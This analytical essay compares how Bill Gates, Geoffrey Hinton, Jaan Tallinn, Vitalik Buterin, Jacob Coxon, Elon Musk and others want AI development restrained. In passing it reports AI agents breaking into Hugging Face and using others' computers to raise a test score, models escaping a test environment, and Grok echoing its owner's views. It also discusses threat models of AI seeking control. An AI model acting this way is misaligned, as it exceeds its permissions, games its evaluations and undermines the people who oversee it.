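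The pause letter came out the same month, and Gates rejected it. He told Reuters that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem, and that people should instead "identify the tricky areas", as Fortune (2023) reported. In the same interview, he said he did not understand who could stop, whether every country would agree to stop, or why anyone should.

In May he gave ABC an argument based more on competition. Bove (2023), in *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk’s call to pause new A.I. research*, quotes him as saying that pausing only "the good guys" would probably do more harm than good, because others could get ahead and use AI for cyberattacks. Bove objects that people will disagree about who the good guys are. Gates also had no assurance that the good guys would stay ahead without a pause. He said only that stopping them would guarantee that they would not.

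Later that month he signed the extinction statement. In a new post on his website, *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, Gates then set aside the long-term question of a superintelligent AI to concentrate on nearer problems such as deepfakes, cyberattacks and lost jobs. Fortune (2023) went too far in July when it described the post as dismissing fears that AI could destroy humanity, since a person can take the risk of extinction seriously and still think it the less urgent subject for a blog post. But Gates believed that society could handle the nearer risks, and he did not ask for development to slow down.

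Gates was still cheerful about jobs in August 2025. Coacci (2025) quotes him as saying that higher productivity could create more jobs and free people for smaller class sizes or longer vacations. In January 2026 he became more guarded. *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon* (Pringle, 2026) reports that his annual letter singled out two risks, bioterrorism and disruption to jobs. The letter was still optimistic overall. Business Today's *Optimism with caveats* (2026) lists no specific policies among his proposals.

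### Why he changed his mind

On 26 August 2026 Gates published an essay of nearly 6,000 words on his website, *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (Gates, 2026). Shorter versions appeared on an American blog as *High tech leader demands restraints on AI* and in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio as *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*. He also gave interviews, including one to the Washington Post, which International Business Times' *Bill Gates Wants AI to Slow Down* (2026) summarises. He told the Post that for the first time in his life he wished a new technology would slow down, and that he was "surprised to feel this way."

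One reason was the speed of progress over the previous year, particularly in programming and cyberattacks. Gates told the New York Times that Claude Code was the third technology to stun him, and that it shocked him because coding is the subject he knows best. The interview appears in the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026).

He also lost confidence in the industry. He told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that people in AI used to name thresholds at which they would stop and think hard. These were AI that makes it easier to build a biological weapon or launch a cyberattack, emotional dependence on machines, large job losses, and loss of control. He said, "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds."

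The evidence is stronger for some of the five than for others. Gates writes in his essay that the effect on white-collar jobs has been modest so far. He had more evidence for loss of control, because agents at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face only the month before. He told GeekWire that he used to think loss of control was a problem many years away but was no longer sure. He mentioned a podcast interview with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had warned that developers understand less of what happens inside their models as the models become more capable.

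Gates also said that the heads of AI companies he knows are all worried in private, except Musk, but that colleagues tell people who speak up to stop because it hurts efforts to raise the next trillion dollars. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the extinction statement in 2023, which is some public evidence that they don't hide their worry. Gates is more convincing on what holds them back. He told GeekWire that most people in the industry say they might slow down if everybody else did.

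### Three harms, with jobs first

Gates's essay sets out three main risks, beginning with the permanent loss of jobs. He distinguishes this from the move from farms to offices, which defenders of AI often cite because it created new work. That move took several generations, he argues, and the new jobs needed human thinking, which AI can now supply. He expects entry-level and mid-level jobs to go first, while most of the new ones will require skills that take years to learn. He thinks robots will begin to compete for some physical tasks in construction and hospitality by the end of the decade.

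Gates also says companies would not hold back on their own, because a company that replaces workers can cut its prices, and its competitors then have to do the same or lose customers to start-ups that will. He expects the largest change once AI makes almost no errors, because companies will then have a strong financial reason to let it work without supervision.

His evidence does not fully support his forecast. He points out that employment has fallen among young workers in the jobs most vulnerable to AI, but not among their older colleagues. This fits his account but does not prove that the losses will be permanent or spread to other kinds of work. He also allows for some offsetting growth, for example in software engineering, where lower costs should create new demand.

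The second risk Gates describes is that AI will help people, and perhaps AI systems, do more harm. He mentions fraud, deepfakes, cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model that finds a flaw in a company's software can help the company repair it or a criminal exploit it, and nobody has managed to separate the two abilities. He is also concerned that governments could use the same tools for surveillance, propaganda and weapons that kill without a human decision. He ends this part of the essay with misalignment. According to Slashdot's *Bill Gates Proposes Major Limits On AI Development*, which relays a CNN report, he warns that more powerful models "could begin to act against our interests and we could lose control".

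The third is damage to children and human relationships. Gates had few friends as a boy and doubts that he would have worked at his social skills with an AI companion that never got angry or challenged him. He also fears that pupils may learn less. Education Week's *Bill Gates’ Stark Warning on AI in Education* (2026) notes that he cites a 2025 study linking heavier AI use with less critical thinking, especially among younger people. This link does not show that AI caused the difference, because people less inclined to think critically may use AI more.

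Gates may not have listed the three in order of severity. He gives jobs the most space in the essay, but in interviews he was most insistent about biological risks. He told the New York Times that a few people with access to advanced AI might be able to develop new pathogens, and that he would happily debate anyone who opposed mandatory reviews of AI that could be used to start a pandemic.

### What he wants governments to do

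Gates's first priority is new institutions. He argues that a labour ministry may understand changes in employment but not the safety risks, and a competition regulator may miss the effects on children, so each country would need a body that can set priorities across departments. He also wants an international organisation that borrows from nuclear weapons inspections, aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer. He says the countries that host the leading AI developers should start meeting now, before competition makes it harder to cooperate. Gates admits that governments move slowly, that the United States and China would have to cooperate to some degree, and that these institutions would take years to build.

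He made his most specific safety proposal in the interview with GeekWire. Governments would require monitoring of any AI model, free or commercial, that can design new molecules, and would make sure that nobody could copy the model elsewhere and remove the monitoring. Because anyone who downloads a model can run it on their own computers and alter it, the rule could in practice forbid developers from releasing such models for download.

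In the United States, by contrast, an order President Trump signed in June 2026 asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release but forbids turning the tests into a licensing requirement. Gates said "the whole thing seems so empty to me" and asked what threshold the government was testing for and what it would do when a model crossed it.

Gates also wants governments to protect workers by setting aside some jobs as "Human Reserved". Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) distinguishes a permanent form, for work that people should always do, from a temporary one, for workers who cannot realistically change careers. The permanent form might cover caring for the dying, and the temporary one construction work by people in their fifties. Gates has discussed with Claude how to raise the reserved share of work to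 40%, partly through shorter working days and earlier retirement. He does not yet know who would choose the jobs, how to stop companies evading the rules, or what would happen to trade with countries that let robots do the same work.

The other proposal is a tax on robots and on AI tokens, the small units of text that companies use to measure and bill for the use of a model. An American employer pays payroll tax on a worker's wages but can usually deduct the cost of a robot straight away, so the tax system favours the robot. Gates first suggested a robot tax in 2017. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, said then that it risked becoming "protectionism against progress", according to Fortune (2026). Gates now concedes that the tax is economically inefficient, but he thinks a society with so much innovation can accept some inefficiency to keep people employed. He wants exemptions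 for plainly beneficial uses such as cheaper medicine and education, which would make the tax harder to administer.

### Does Gates ask for a slowdown?

Gates wrote that a tax would slow "the rush away from human labor a little". That would affect how fast companies adopt AI, while developers could go on training more capable models. A high enough tax might reduce developers' revenue and leave them less to spend on training, but he does not present it as a way to slow research. Some news reports nevertheless gave the impression that he wants slower AI development. Good Morning America described his taxes as ways of slowing the technology's advance, and a Slashdot headline said he was proposing major limits on AI development.

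Both shorter versions leave out the passage of the essay where Gates directly addresses a slowdown. Gizmodo's *Bill Gates Warns Humanity About AI* quotes his phrase "credible plan for slowing down AI advances". Gates would probably support such a plan if it covered the whole world, but he does not expect one because the geopolitical and economic incentives to go "full speed ahead" are too strong. Gulf News' *Bill Gates warns AI could destroy jobs within a decade* makes it sound as if he meant any plan for easing the world into the AI era. He also calls for a plan of that kind and proposes parts of one.

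So Gates would like AI development to slow down, but he does not call for it. The phrase in Gizmodo's headline, "we do not have the luxury of moving slowly", refers to governments. He wants them to act quickly because he assumes that AI development will not slow down.

Gates has changed his position less since 2023 than the headlines suggest. Of the three doubts he raised with Reuters, he has dropped only the last, about why anyone should stop. He still does not see who could stop everyone or how every country would agree. Yet he believes governments can break the standoff between companies over monitoring dangerous models, and he wants an international body with some of the powers of nuclear inspectors. If countries could agree on that, they might also agree on a slower pace. Gates could reply that checking models for one dangerous ability is much easier than restraining an entire industry,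 but he would still need to explain why an international body should stop there.

### The five questions

| Question | Steve Wozniak | Bill Gates (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What harm? | Fraud and impersonation; dependence on AI | Lost jobs, attacks by criminals and governments, harm to children; more recently, loss of control |
| What cause? | Misuse, and companies that put money first | Competition between companies, misuse and, to a lesser extent, misalignment |
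| What action? | Labels and human responsibility for AI content; also signed for a pause (2023) and a prohibition (2025) | New institutions, mandatory monitoring, taxes on AI and reserved jobs |
| Who must act? | Regulators, and whoever publishes AI content | Governments, together with a new international body |
| When does it end? | Only in the texts he signed: after at least six months (2023), or once scientists and the public agree (2025) | No general end point; some job protections would be temporary |

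Gates has a fuller set of proposals, but only Wozniak has endorsed an explicit limit on what companies may build. Wozniak's calls for restraint come almost entirely from texts that other people wrote. Gates wrote his own proposals, which would regulate how people use AI without limiting its overall capabilities.

### Their ties to Apple and Microsoft

Wozniak left his full-time work at Apple in 1985 but has said he remains on the payroll, out of loyalty, for a token weekly sum. Apple has less at stake in frontier models than its rivals. Rogelberg reports that it put $12.7 billion into AI capital spending in its 2025 financial year, compared with about $300 billion for Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet combined, and that it relies on Google's Gemini to power Siri. A slowdown would probably hurt Apple less than those companies, though there is no sign that this influences Wozniak.

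Gates has closer ties to the industry. He left Microsoft's board in 2020, but the company said he would continue to advise its chief executive, Satya Nadella, on technology. By the summer of 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, so his argument against a pause that year suited the company he had founded. Gulf News reports that he still acknowledges deep financial ties to the technology industry. He says the profits from his investments will go to his foundation, which plans to spend its remaining $200 billion over two decades.

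His 2026 proposals would mostly go against those interests, since a token tax and mandatory monitoring would raise costs for the companies that sell AI. That makes his change of mind more believable. Gates told the New York Times that his wealth and his record at Microsoft might make him a flawed messenger. A federal judge found in 2000 that the company had repeatedly abused its monopoly while he ran it. In the interview he avoided criticising any company by name, including Microsoft, which is among those racing to help businesses adopt the AI that he expects to replace their workers.

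## Geoffrey Hinton, Jaan Tallinn and others who want binding limits

Most of the six people in this section think governments should try to make every company and country slow down together, which Gates doubts anyone could do. Hinton and Jacob Coxon did research for leading AI companies, and Jaan Tallinn invested in two of them. Emad Mostaque and Connor Leahy ran AI start-ups. Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, and has designed a way to slow AI through the chips it runs on.

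### Why Hinton left Google

Hinton spent most of his career on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. He helped develop backpropagation, the method nearly all current models use to make those adjustments, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Google bought his start-up in 2013, and he worked there for the next ten years.

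Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in spring 2023. The National (2025) links his departure to weak regulation and the prospect of large job losses. According to SBS News' *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026), Hinton himself stressed that he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. When a newspaper implied that he had left to criticise Google, he corrected it and said the company had acted very responsibly. He was worried about the technology no matter who built it, which points towards rules for every company.

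He talks most about loss of control, but he still warns about other dangers. In summer 2026 he told a conference of state legislators in Chicago that the public was "correct to be worried" about AI. *Engineer Who Helped Create AI Says 'We're Toast'* (Oliveto, 2026) reports that he spoke there about lost jobs, and about fake images and recordings that make it hard to know what is real.

### His argument from shared learning

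Hinton used to think that the brain learned better than computer models and that the models would improve by becoming more like it. He changed his mind in early 2023, after working at Google on low-power computers that would imitate the brain, because he saw that ordinary digital computers have an advantage no brain can match.

Everything a neural network has learned is stored in its connection strengths, which are numbers. A company can run thousands of identical copies of a model and give each one different material to learn from. Each copy works out how its numbers should change, the computers average the changes, and every copy applies the result, so all of them learn what any one of them learned. People cannot do this, because no two brains are wired alike and one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's head. They have to teach each other through language, which is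 far slower.

Hinton also pointed out that the human brain has about 100 trillion connections, while he put the largest language models of 2023 at a trillion at most. GPT-4 nevertheless contained far more facts than any one person knows. He concluded that backpropagation might be a better way to learn than whatever the brain uses.

This is a good argument that machines could come to know more than people, but it does not show that they would be dangerous. For that, Hinton argues separately that a system able to set its own intermediate goals will probably discover that more control helps with almost any task, so it may seek control even though nobody asked it to. The Hugging Face break-in offers some support. OpenAI's agents used other people's computers to try to get a better test score, but they showed little sign of seeking power in general. The episode therefore illustrates how AI systems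 set intermediate goals better than it illustrates how they might seek control. In December 2024 Hinton put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years at 10% to 20%, a personal judgment for which he has no formula.

### From doubting a pause to signing a prohibition

Hinton did not sign the pause letter. In May 2023 he told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic", partly because other countries, such as China, would carry on. He thought stopping might be quite sensible if it were possible. He wanted companies to put far more effort into learning how to control AI. He did not know what to recommend for AI, whereas he considered the remedy for climate change obvious, even if people don't apply it.

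By October 2025, Hinton was prepared to recommend prohibiting superintelligence. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) named him among the leading signatories of a statement calling for the ban. The headline makes the request sound broader than it was, because "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI roughly as capable as a person, while the statement covers only systems that would greatly surpass people.

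A conditional ban suits Hinton's views better than a six-month pause did, since he has always thought the research problem was hard and six months would not have solved it. As a possible solution, he proposed in August 2025 that developers try to give AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child, though nobody knows how to do this. A mother is his example of a more intelligent being that lets a less intelligent one influence it. He has said much less about why a ban would be any more realistic than the pause he dismissed in 2023.

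### What Hinton told Congress

On 16 September 2026 Hinton briefed members of Congress at a closed meeting in the Capitol, organised by Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists two other planned speakers: Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in.

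Hinton told reporters that AI was now "designing better AI" and would get out of control unless people did something. "We need to slow down," he said. He called the Hugging Face break-in a "little Chernobyl". Asked how long lawmakers had, he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), which cites NBC News.

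Hinton's quoted words are about the time left to pass safeguards, but the SBS News headline presented them as a warning that people would probably lose control within a year. He said many researchers expected superintelligence in "only a few years", which is a longer and vaguer period. His remark that AI is designing better AI needs qualifying, because Anthropic's figures for August 2026 show Claude leading about a quarter of the company's research and development, with a person supervising.

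Sanders had invited both parties, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came. Kennedy thought even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior, independent species was enough to take seriously, but that Congress was not ready to attempt a worldwide solution. He had asked the Senate to quickly pass a bill meant to stop AI agents from escaping human control, but another Republican, Rand Paul, had blocked it. In the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had proposed that developers keep the technical ability to shut down their most powerful models, and that the government have a procedure for ordering a shutdown. Either bill could help in an emergency, but neither would bring the slowdown Hinton had asked for.

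A week later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a bill to slow AI development. It would ban superintelligence permanently, so it goes further than the statement Hinton signed, which sets conditions for lifting the prohibition.

### Jaan Tallinn's case for limits

Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. He became interested in AI risk in 2009 after reading essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later found the pause letter too weak. Tallinn has since spent much of his fortune on the subject. He helped found a research centre on extinction risks at the University of Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014.

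He often describes AI as an environmental risk. People need breathable air and a narrow range of temperatures, but machines don't. An AI that no longer depended on people might therefore change the planet to suit itself without being hostile to them, much as people destroy habitats when they build cities. The argument depends on such an AI being able to act on a huge scale in the physical world, which many critics think is a long way off.

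Tallinn's case for binding limits also rests on what AI developers believe. He said in 2023 that he had not met anyone at the leading companies who thought the next generation of models had less than a 1% chance of destroying humanity. His claim covers only the people he had met, and those who worry about AI have more reason to talk to him. He argues that if the developers he knows accept such odds, the public should have a say, because it shares the risk.

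The measures Tallinn has listed as his philanthropic priorities are more specific than anything in the two FLI statements. They include certification for large data centres, limits on the computing power that developers may use, legal liability, labels on AI products, committees that could veto dangerous projects and a global off-switch. Most would require government action. The pause letter, which he signed, called for a pause of at least six months, but he has not said what would have to happen before governments could lift the limits on computing power.

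### His investments in DeepMind and Anthropic

Tallinn helped fund two of the companies he wants governments to restrain. He was an early investor in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million.

He gives two main reasons for investing. Promising AI companies will find money anyway, so an investor who cares about safety may replace one who does not. Owning a share also gives him access to the people who make the decisions. He has acknowledged a drawback, telling the news site Semafor in April 2023 that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation", meaning that the world had gained another developer of powerful AI.

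Tallinn's first reason, that someone else would have paid, has become weaker with time. In 2021 few investors would have backed a new company devoted to AI safety, so Anthropic might not have started without his money, which makes him more responsible for its existence. His second reason is difficult to test because nobody outside the companies can tell what he persuaded them to do. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Anthropic's valuation at its stock market listing could approach $2 trillion. A strict limit on frontier models would probably reduce the value of any shares Tallinn still holds, so his support for one goes against his financial interest.

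### Vitalik Buterin's pause button

Buterin has ties to FLI too, having given it cryptocurrency with a market value of hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. He doesn't share all its views, since he likes most new technology and distrusts central control. In a November 2023 essay he put the chance that AI destroys humanity at about 10% and argued for speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves, such as better vaccines and more secure software.

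In January 2025 he added a plan for slowing AI down in case defence was not enough. He would start with legal liability for people who use, deploy or develop AI. If stronger measures were needed, he favoured a "soft pause" that would cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years.

Manufacturers would build a secure component into every industrial AI chip, but not into consumer devices. The chip would run only if it received a new digital signature every week from each of three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so the bodies could not switch off one country's data centres and leave another's running. If any one body withheld its signature, the large data centres would stop within a week.

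The design is clever because no official has to define superintelligence or inspect a laboratory. But it would stop medical research in the same data centres along with the dangerous training runs. The chips that companies have already installed don't contain the component, so governments would have to replace or register an enormous number of them before the button worked properly. Buterin meant the pause to fall in a critical period, but he didn't say who would recognise that period or how. He is clearer than most of the others about when the restraint would end, which is after a year or two. He thinks people could achieve far more in that time than in ordinary times, because they would know the danger was close.

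### Emad Mostaque and Connor Leahy

Mostaque and Leahy both signed the pause letter after helping to make powerful AI widely available. Mostaque's company, Stability AI, released the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 for anyone to download. Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that published some of the first large language models outside the big companies. Its GPT-J was the largest freely available model of its kind when it came out in 2021.

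Mostaque has the weakest claim to be counted as a supporter of binding limits. Soon after signing the letter calling for a six-month pause, he wrote on Twitter that he did not think the pause was the best idea and did not agree with everything in the letter. He left Stability AI in March 2024, saying that the concentration of power in AI was bad for everyone and that he would work on decentralised AI. That goal is hard to reconcile with a ban, because no government can reliably recall a model once its developer has released it for download, and any limit becomes harder to enforce as such models spread.

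Leahy co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company, in 2022. In 2026 he announced that it was closing and became US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. He doubts that current training makes models safe. He thinks it makes them appear friendly while their thinking remains alien, and that an unexpected prompt can expose this. In 2023 he argued that if people build systems that are better than humans at science, business and politics and do not control them, the future will belong to those systems.

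*A Narrow Path*, which ControlAI published in October 2024, proposes that governments prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years and use the time to build international institutions and a science of safe AI. By the end of 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems, but Britain has not passed such a law.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

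Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, worked on pretraining for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned, and warned that AI developers sincerely fear their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030. The post had more than 150 million views within a few days.

He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of different failings. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him as writing that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He said people at Anthropic had, but felt they had to win the race themselves because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company should not be able to start on its own. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) describes the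 situation as a trap in which everyone sees the danger but nobody dares to stop alone.

Senior colleagues confirmed part of Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that staff believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within a decade and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that concern rises with seniority. Both men were giving personal opinions. Coxon told CNN that present models pose no risk of extinction, and Hubinger said the same.

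There is less evidence for the accusation that "neither company is acting responsibly." In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would force it to cut corners later. He had also been at Anthropic for only four months. He gave up a good deal of money by leaving two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI.

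Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, criticized Coxon for offering no documents, examples of misconduct or legislation. She is right about the documents, but his complaint was mainly about the race, which is public knowledge. He also made a request, though a loose one. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he wanted companies to coordinate and suggested that they might need to temporarily stop improving their models' capabilities. He urged researchers still at the companies to "call for different conditions".

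The day after the post, Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council, which was considering a "kill switch" for rogue AI and outside checks on some systems before companies could use them in the city. Dugan, in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, reports that Coxon now thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control on the present course. He told the council that a kill switch might help in the short term, but "We need some kind of slowdown on the frontier model development" (The Business Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*). He did not say how slow development should be, and a city can do little about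 training runs in other states.

### Six sets of answers

| Person | What harm? | What cause? | What action? | Who must act? | When does it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Loss of control; also lost jobs and fakes | AI that seeks control as a means to other goals | A slowdown, and a prohibition on superintelligence | Governments | When scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
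| Jaan Tallinn | Extinction | Companies building AI they cannot control | Limits on computing power, certification, vetoes | Mainly governments | After at least six months (2023 letter); otherwise open |
| Vitalik Buterin | Extinction or permanent loss of control | AI that advances faster than defences | Liability first, then a cut in computing power | Governments, chip makers and three international bodies | After one or two years |
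| Emad Mostaque | Power in too few hands | Centralised AI companies | Signed for a pause, with reservations; prefers decentralised AI | Companies, then governments (2023 letter) | After at least six months (2023 letter) |
| Connor Leahy | Extinction | Training that hides how alien AI is | A ban on superintelligence | Governments, through international institutions | After 20 years, in ControlAI's plan |
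| Jacob Coxon | Loss of control, possibly extinction | A race between companies | A slowdown, perhaps a temporary ban on better models | Companies together, and lawmakers | No stated condition |

### Can a government define and enforce a ban?

Critics say a ban on superintelligence would fail because no law can describe a system that does not exist yet, and no inspector could find it in time. The Sanders–Casar bill shows how hard such a ban is to draft. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that the bill covers AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks, or that could plan the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first test, like the definitions in the 2025 statement, works only on a finished system. The second is unclear because chatbots can already write bad plans for almost anything, and officials could not safely test whether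 a better plan would succeed.

Supporters can answer by proposing to ban the steps that lead to superintelligence. *A Narrow Path* would forbid AI that improves other AI or breaks out of its environment, and the bill has similar rules. The bill would also pause the most powerful systems until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place. Regulators can observe these steps earlier than superintelligence itself, but they would still have to define them. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, for example, so regulators would have to decide when help with research becomes "AI building AI". OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026, so a strict reading of the bill might ban them, despite Casar's assurance that nobody would lose ChatGPT.

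Tallinn and Buterin propose controls on computing power, which is easier to measure than intelligence. Frontier training needs huge data centres and specialised chips from a few manufacturers, so a large project is difficult to hide completely. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and in time it would restrict ordinary businesses and universities. Limits on computing power can probably delay development by years, but they would be a poor basis for a permanent ban.

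Enforcement across borders is harder still. Hinton argues that rivals have a reason to cooperate on this danger even while they fight over others, because no government wants to lose control to a machine. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in the same way to avoid nuclear war. A shared interest makes a treaty possible, but each side would still need to verify that the other was keeping it. Among these six positions, only Buterin's proposal for chips addresses verification in detail, and no government has adopted it.

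Amodei remains unconvinced, writing in November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build it first and the benefits would be great. Casar replied that "Laws are better" than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). His reply does not address foreign developers, but it is a stronger answer to the leading American companies, which all say they cannot stop alone. A federal law could bind them all at once without another country's consent, and the Sanders–Casar bill includes prison sentences of up to 20 years. The bill has little chance in the present Congress, where Republicans hold the majority.

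## Elon Musk: warning about AI and building it

Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone else in the industry, and he helped found two of its main developers, OpenAI and xAI. Unlike most campaigners for binding limits, who would lose little if governments adopted them, he runs a company that the limits would restrict.

### His warnings and his companies

In October 2014 Musk told an audience at MIT that people working on AI were "summoning the demon". The technology site TechRadar later made the line a quote of the day in *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). The table lists his main statements alongside his business moves.

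| Date | Warnings and calls for restraint | Ventures |
|---|---|---|
| August and October 2014 | Says AI may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons; "summoning the demon" | |
| December 2015 | | Co-founds OpenAI as a non-profit |
| February 2018 | | Leaves OpenAI's board |
| 9 March 2023 | | Incorporates xAI in Nevada |
| Late March 2023 | Signs the pause letter, which is dated 22 March | |
| July 2023 | Says he would pause advanced AI if he could | Announces xAI |
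| November 2023 | | Releases xAI's first model, Grok |
| August 2024 | Supports SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill | |
| February 2026 | | Merges xAI into SpaceX |
| July 2026 | Says there is no point in trying to slow AI; proposes that rivals review each other's models | Releases Grok 4.5 |
| September 2026 | "Dario is right" | |

Musk's estimate of the danger has risen. After a closed Senate meeting in September 2023, he told reporters that the chance of AI killing everyone was low but "above zero", according to SiliconANGLE's *Musk says AI could ‘kill us all’* (2023). Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?* reports that he has since put it at 10% to 20%, and that in 2026 he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that he feared a "Terminator outcome". Alexey Lukatsky, a security consultant interviewed by the Russian-language news outlet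 RTVI, pointed out that the figure isn't based on a statistical model, because there is no sample of earlier civilisations that built such machines.

### Did he want time to catch up?

Critics of the pause letter suspected that Musk wanted his rivals to stand still while he caught up. The timing gives this some support. He had incorporated xAI about two weeks before the letter's date, and in April 2023 the press reported that he had bought thousands of processors to train AI for a project at Twitter. Grok still scored below GPT-4, the letter's threshold, in xAI's own tests when it came out that November, so a six-month pause would not have slowed the company.

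Musk says he never expected a pause. *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) quotes him telling a conference in France in June 2023 that he had only wanted to state his view "for the record". If so, he can't have been counting on a six-month head start, though he could still have gained if the public came to see OpenAI as reckless. He also gave his first warnings before he had an AI company to protect.

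Musk's support for SB 1047 is better evidence in his favour. If a model cost more than $100 million to train, the California bill would have required its developer to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Musk said it was a "tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill, which would have covered xAI as well as its larger rivals. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Musk's support shows that he would accept rules for his own company. It doesn't show whether he would accept a limit on how fast the company develops AI, because the bill would not have slowed development directly.

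### "If you can't beat them, join them"

Musk says he is building AI because nobody can stop its development and a developer he trusts should take part. He also says that an AI designed to seek the truth would be safer than the alternatives.

When Musk announced xAI in July 2023, he said he would pause the most advanced AI if he could but did not think that was realistic. He went further three years later in an interview with The Economist. Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) summarises his view that superintelligence is now inevitable and that there is no point in trying to stop or slow it. RTVI reports that he would probably not press a button to stop AI development if one existed.

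Musk's hopes for AI explain that answer better than the claim that nobody can stop it. Someone who builds AI only because others will build it anyway ought to press the button, since it would stop the others too. Musk told The Economist that within ten years everyone would have whatever they needed, at least in economies that embrace AI. By July 2026 he seems to have been building AI largely because he wanted it to exist.

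In the same interview, Musk recalled that he had set up OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that Anthropic had then split off from OpenAI, and that his actions had unintentionally sped up AI development. He concluded that if you can't beat them, you should join them. But this history is the best evidence against his argument, because he had already joined once, in 2015, and the result was two more competitors for Google. Founders who enter the race to make it safer also give others more reason to believe that it can't be stopped.

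A trusted developer makes the world safer only if it replaces a worse one or persuades the others to be more careful. Otherwise it is one more company that can make a mistake or have its models stolen. According to Fortune (2024), Musk wrote in March 2024 that a state could easily steal OpenAI's intellectual property, but he did not explain why xAI would be a harder target.

### Would a truth-seeking AI be safer?

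Musk said in a television interview in April 2023 that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe.

The idea has some merit, because an AI that told its developers the truth about what it was doing would be much easier to supervise than one that deceived them. But Musk needs the AI to value people, and curiosity does not guarantee that. Scientists often harm the animals they study. An AI might find people interesting and keep a few of them in captivity, or eventually decide that it had learned enough. Developers would also need a reliable way to train an AI to want the truth, the same unsolved alignment problem they face with any other aim.

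Grok's behaviour has so far done little to support the theory. In July 2025 users found that its newest version sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on contentious subjects such as the war in Gaza. Earlier that week Grok had praised Hitler on X, Musk's social network, after xAI had instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI apologised and changed the instructions. Both episodes show that xAI had trouble getting a system much simpler than a superintelligence to pursue the truth independently of its owner. They do not refute a theory about superintelligence, because they concern how a company configured a chatbot.

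### How outsiders rate xAI's safety

If Musk's case for building AI depends on xAI being more trustworthy than its rivals, its safety grades weaken that case. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of independent experts to grade AI companies on their safety practices. In both July and December 2025, xAI received a D and Anthropic a C+. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so it is not a neutral judge of the industry, but it has no obvious reason to be harsher on Musk, who gave it $10 million in 2015, than on Amodei.

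Researchers outside xAI have complained about the company's secrecy. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety test results, Samuel Marks of Anthropic called this "reckless". Marks works for a competitor, but the omission was a matter of public record. xAI published a report on the model the following month.

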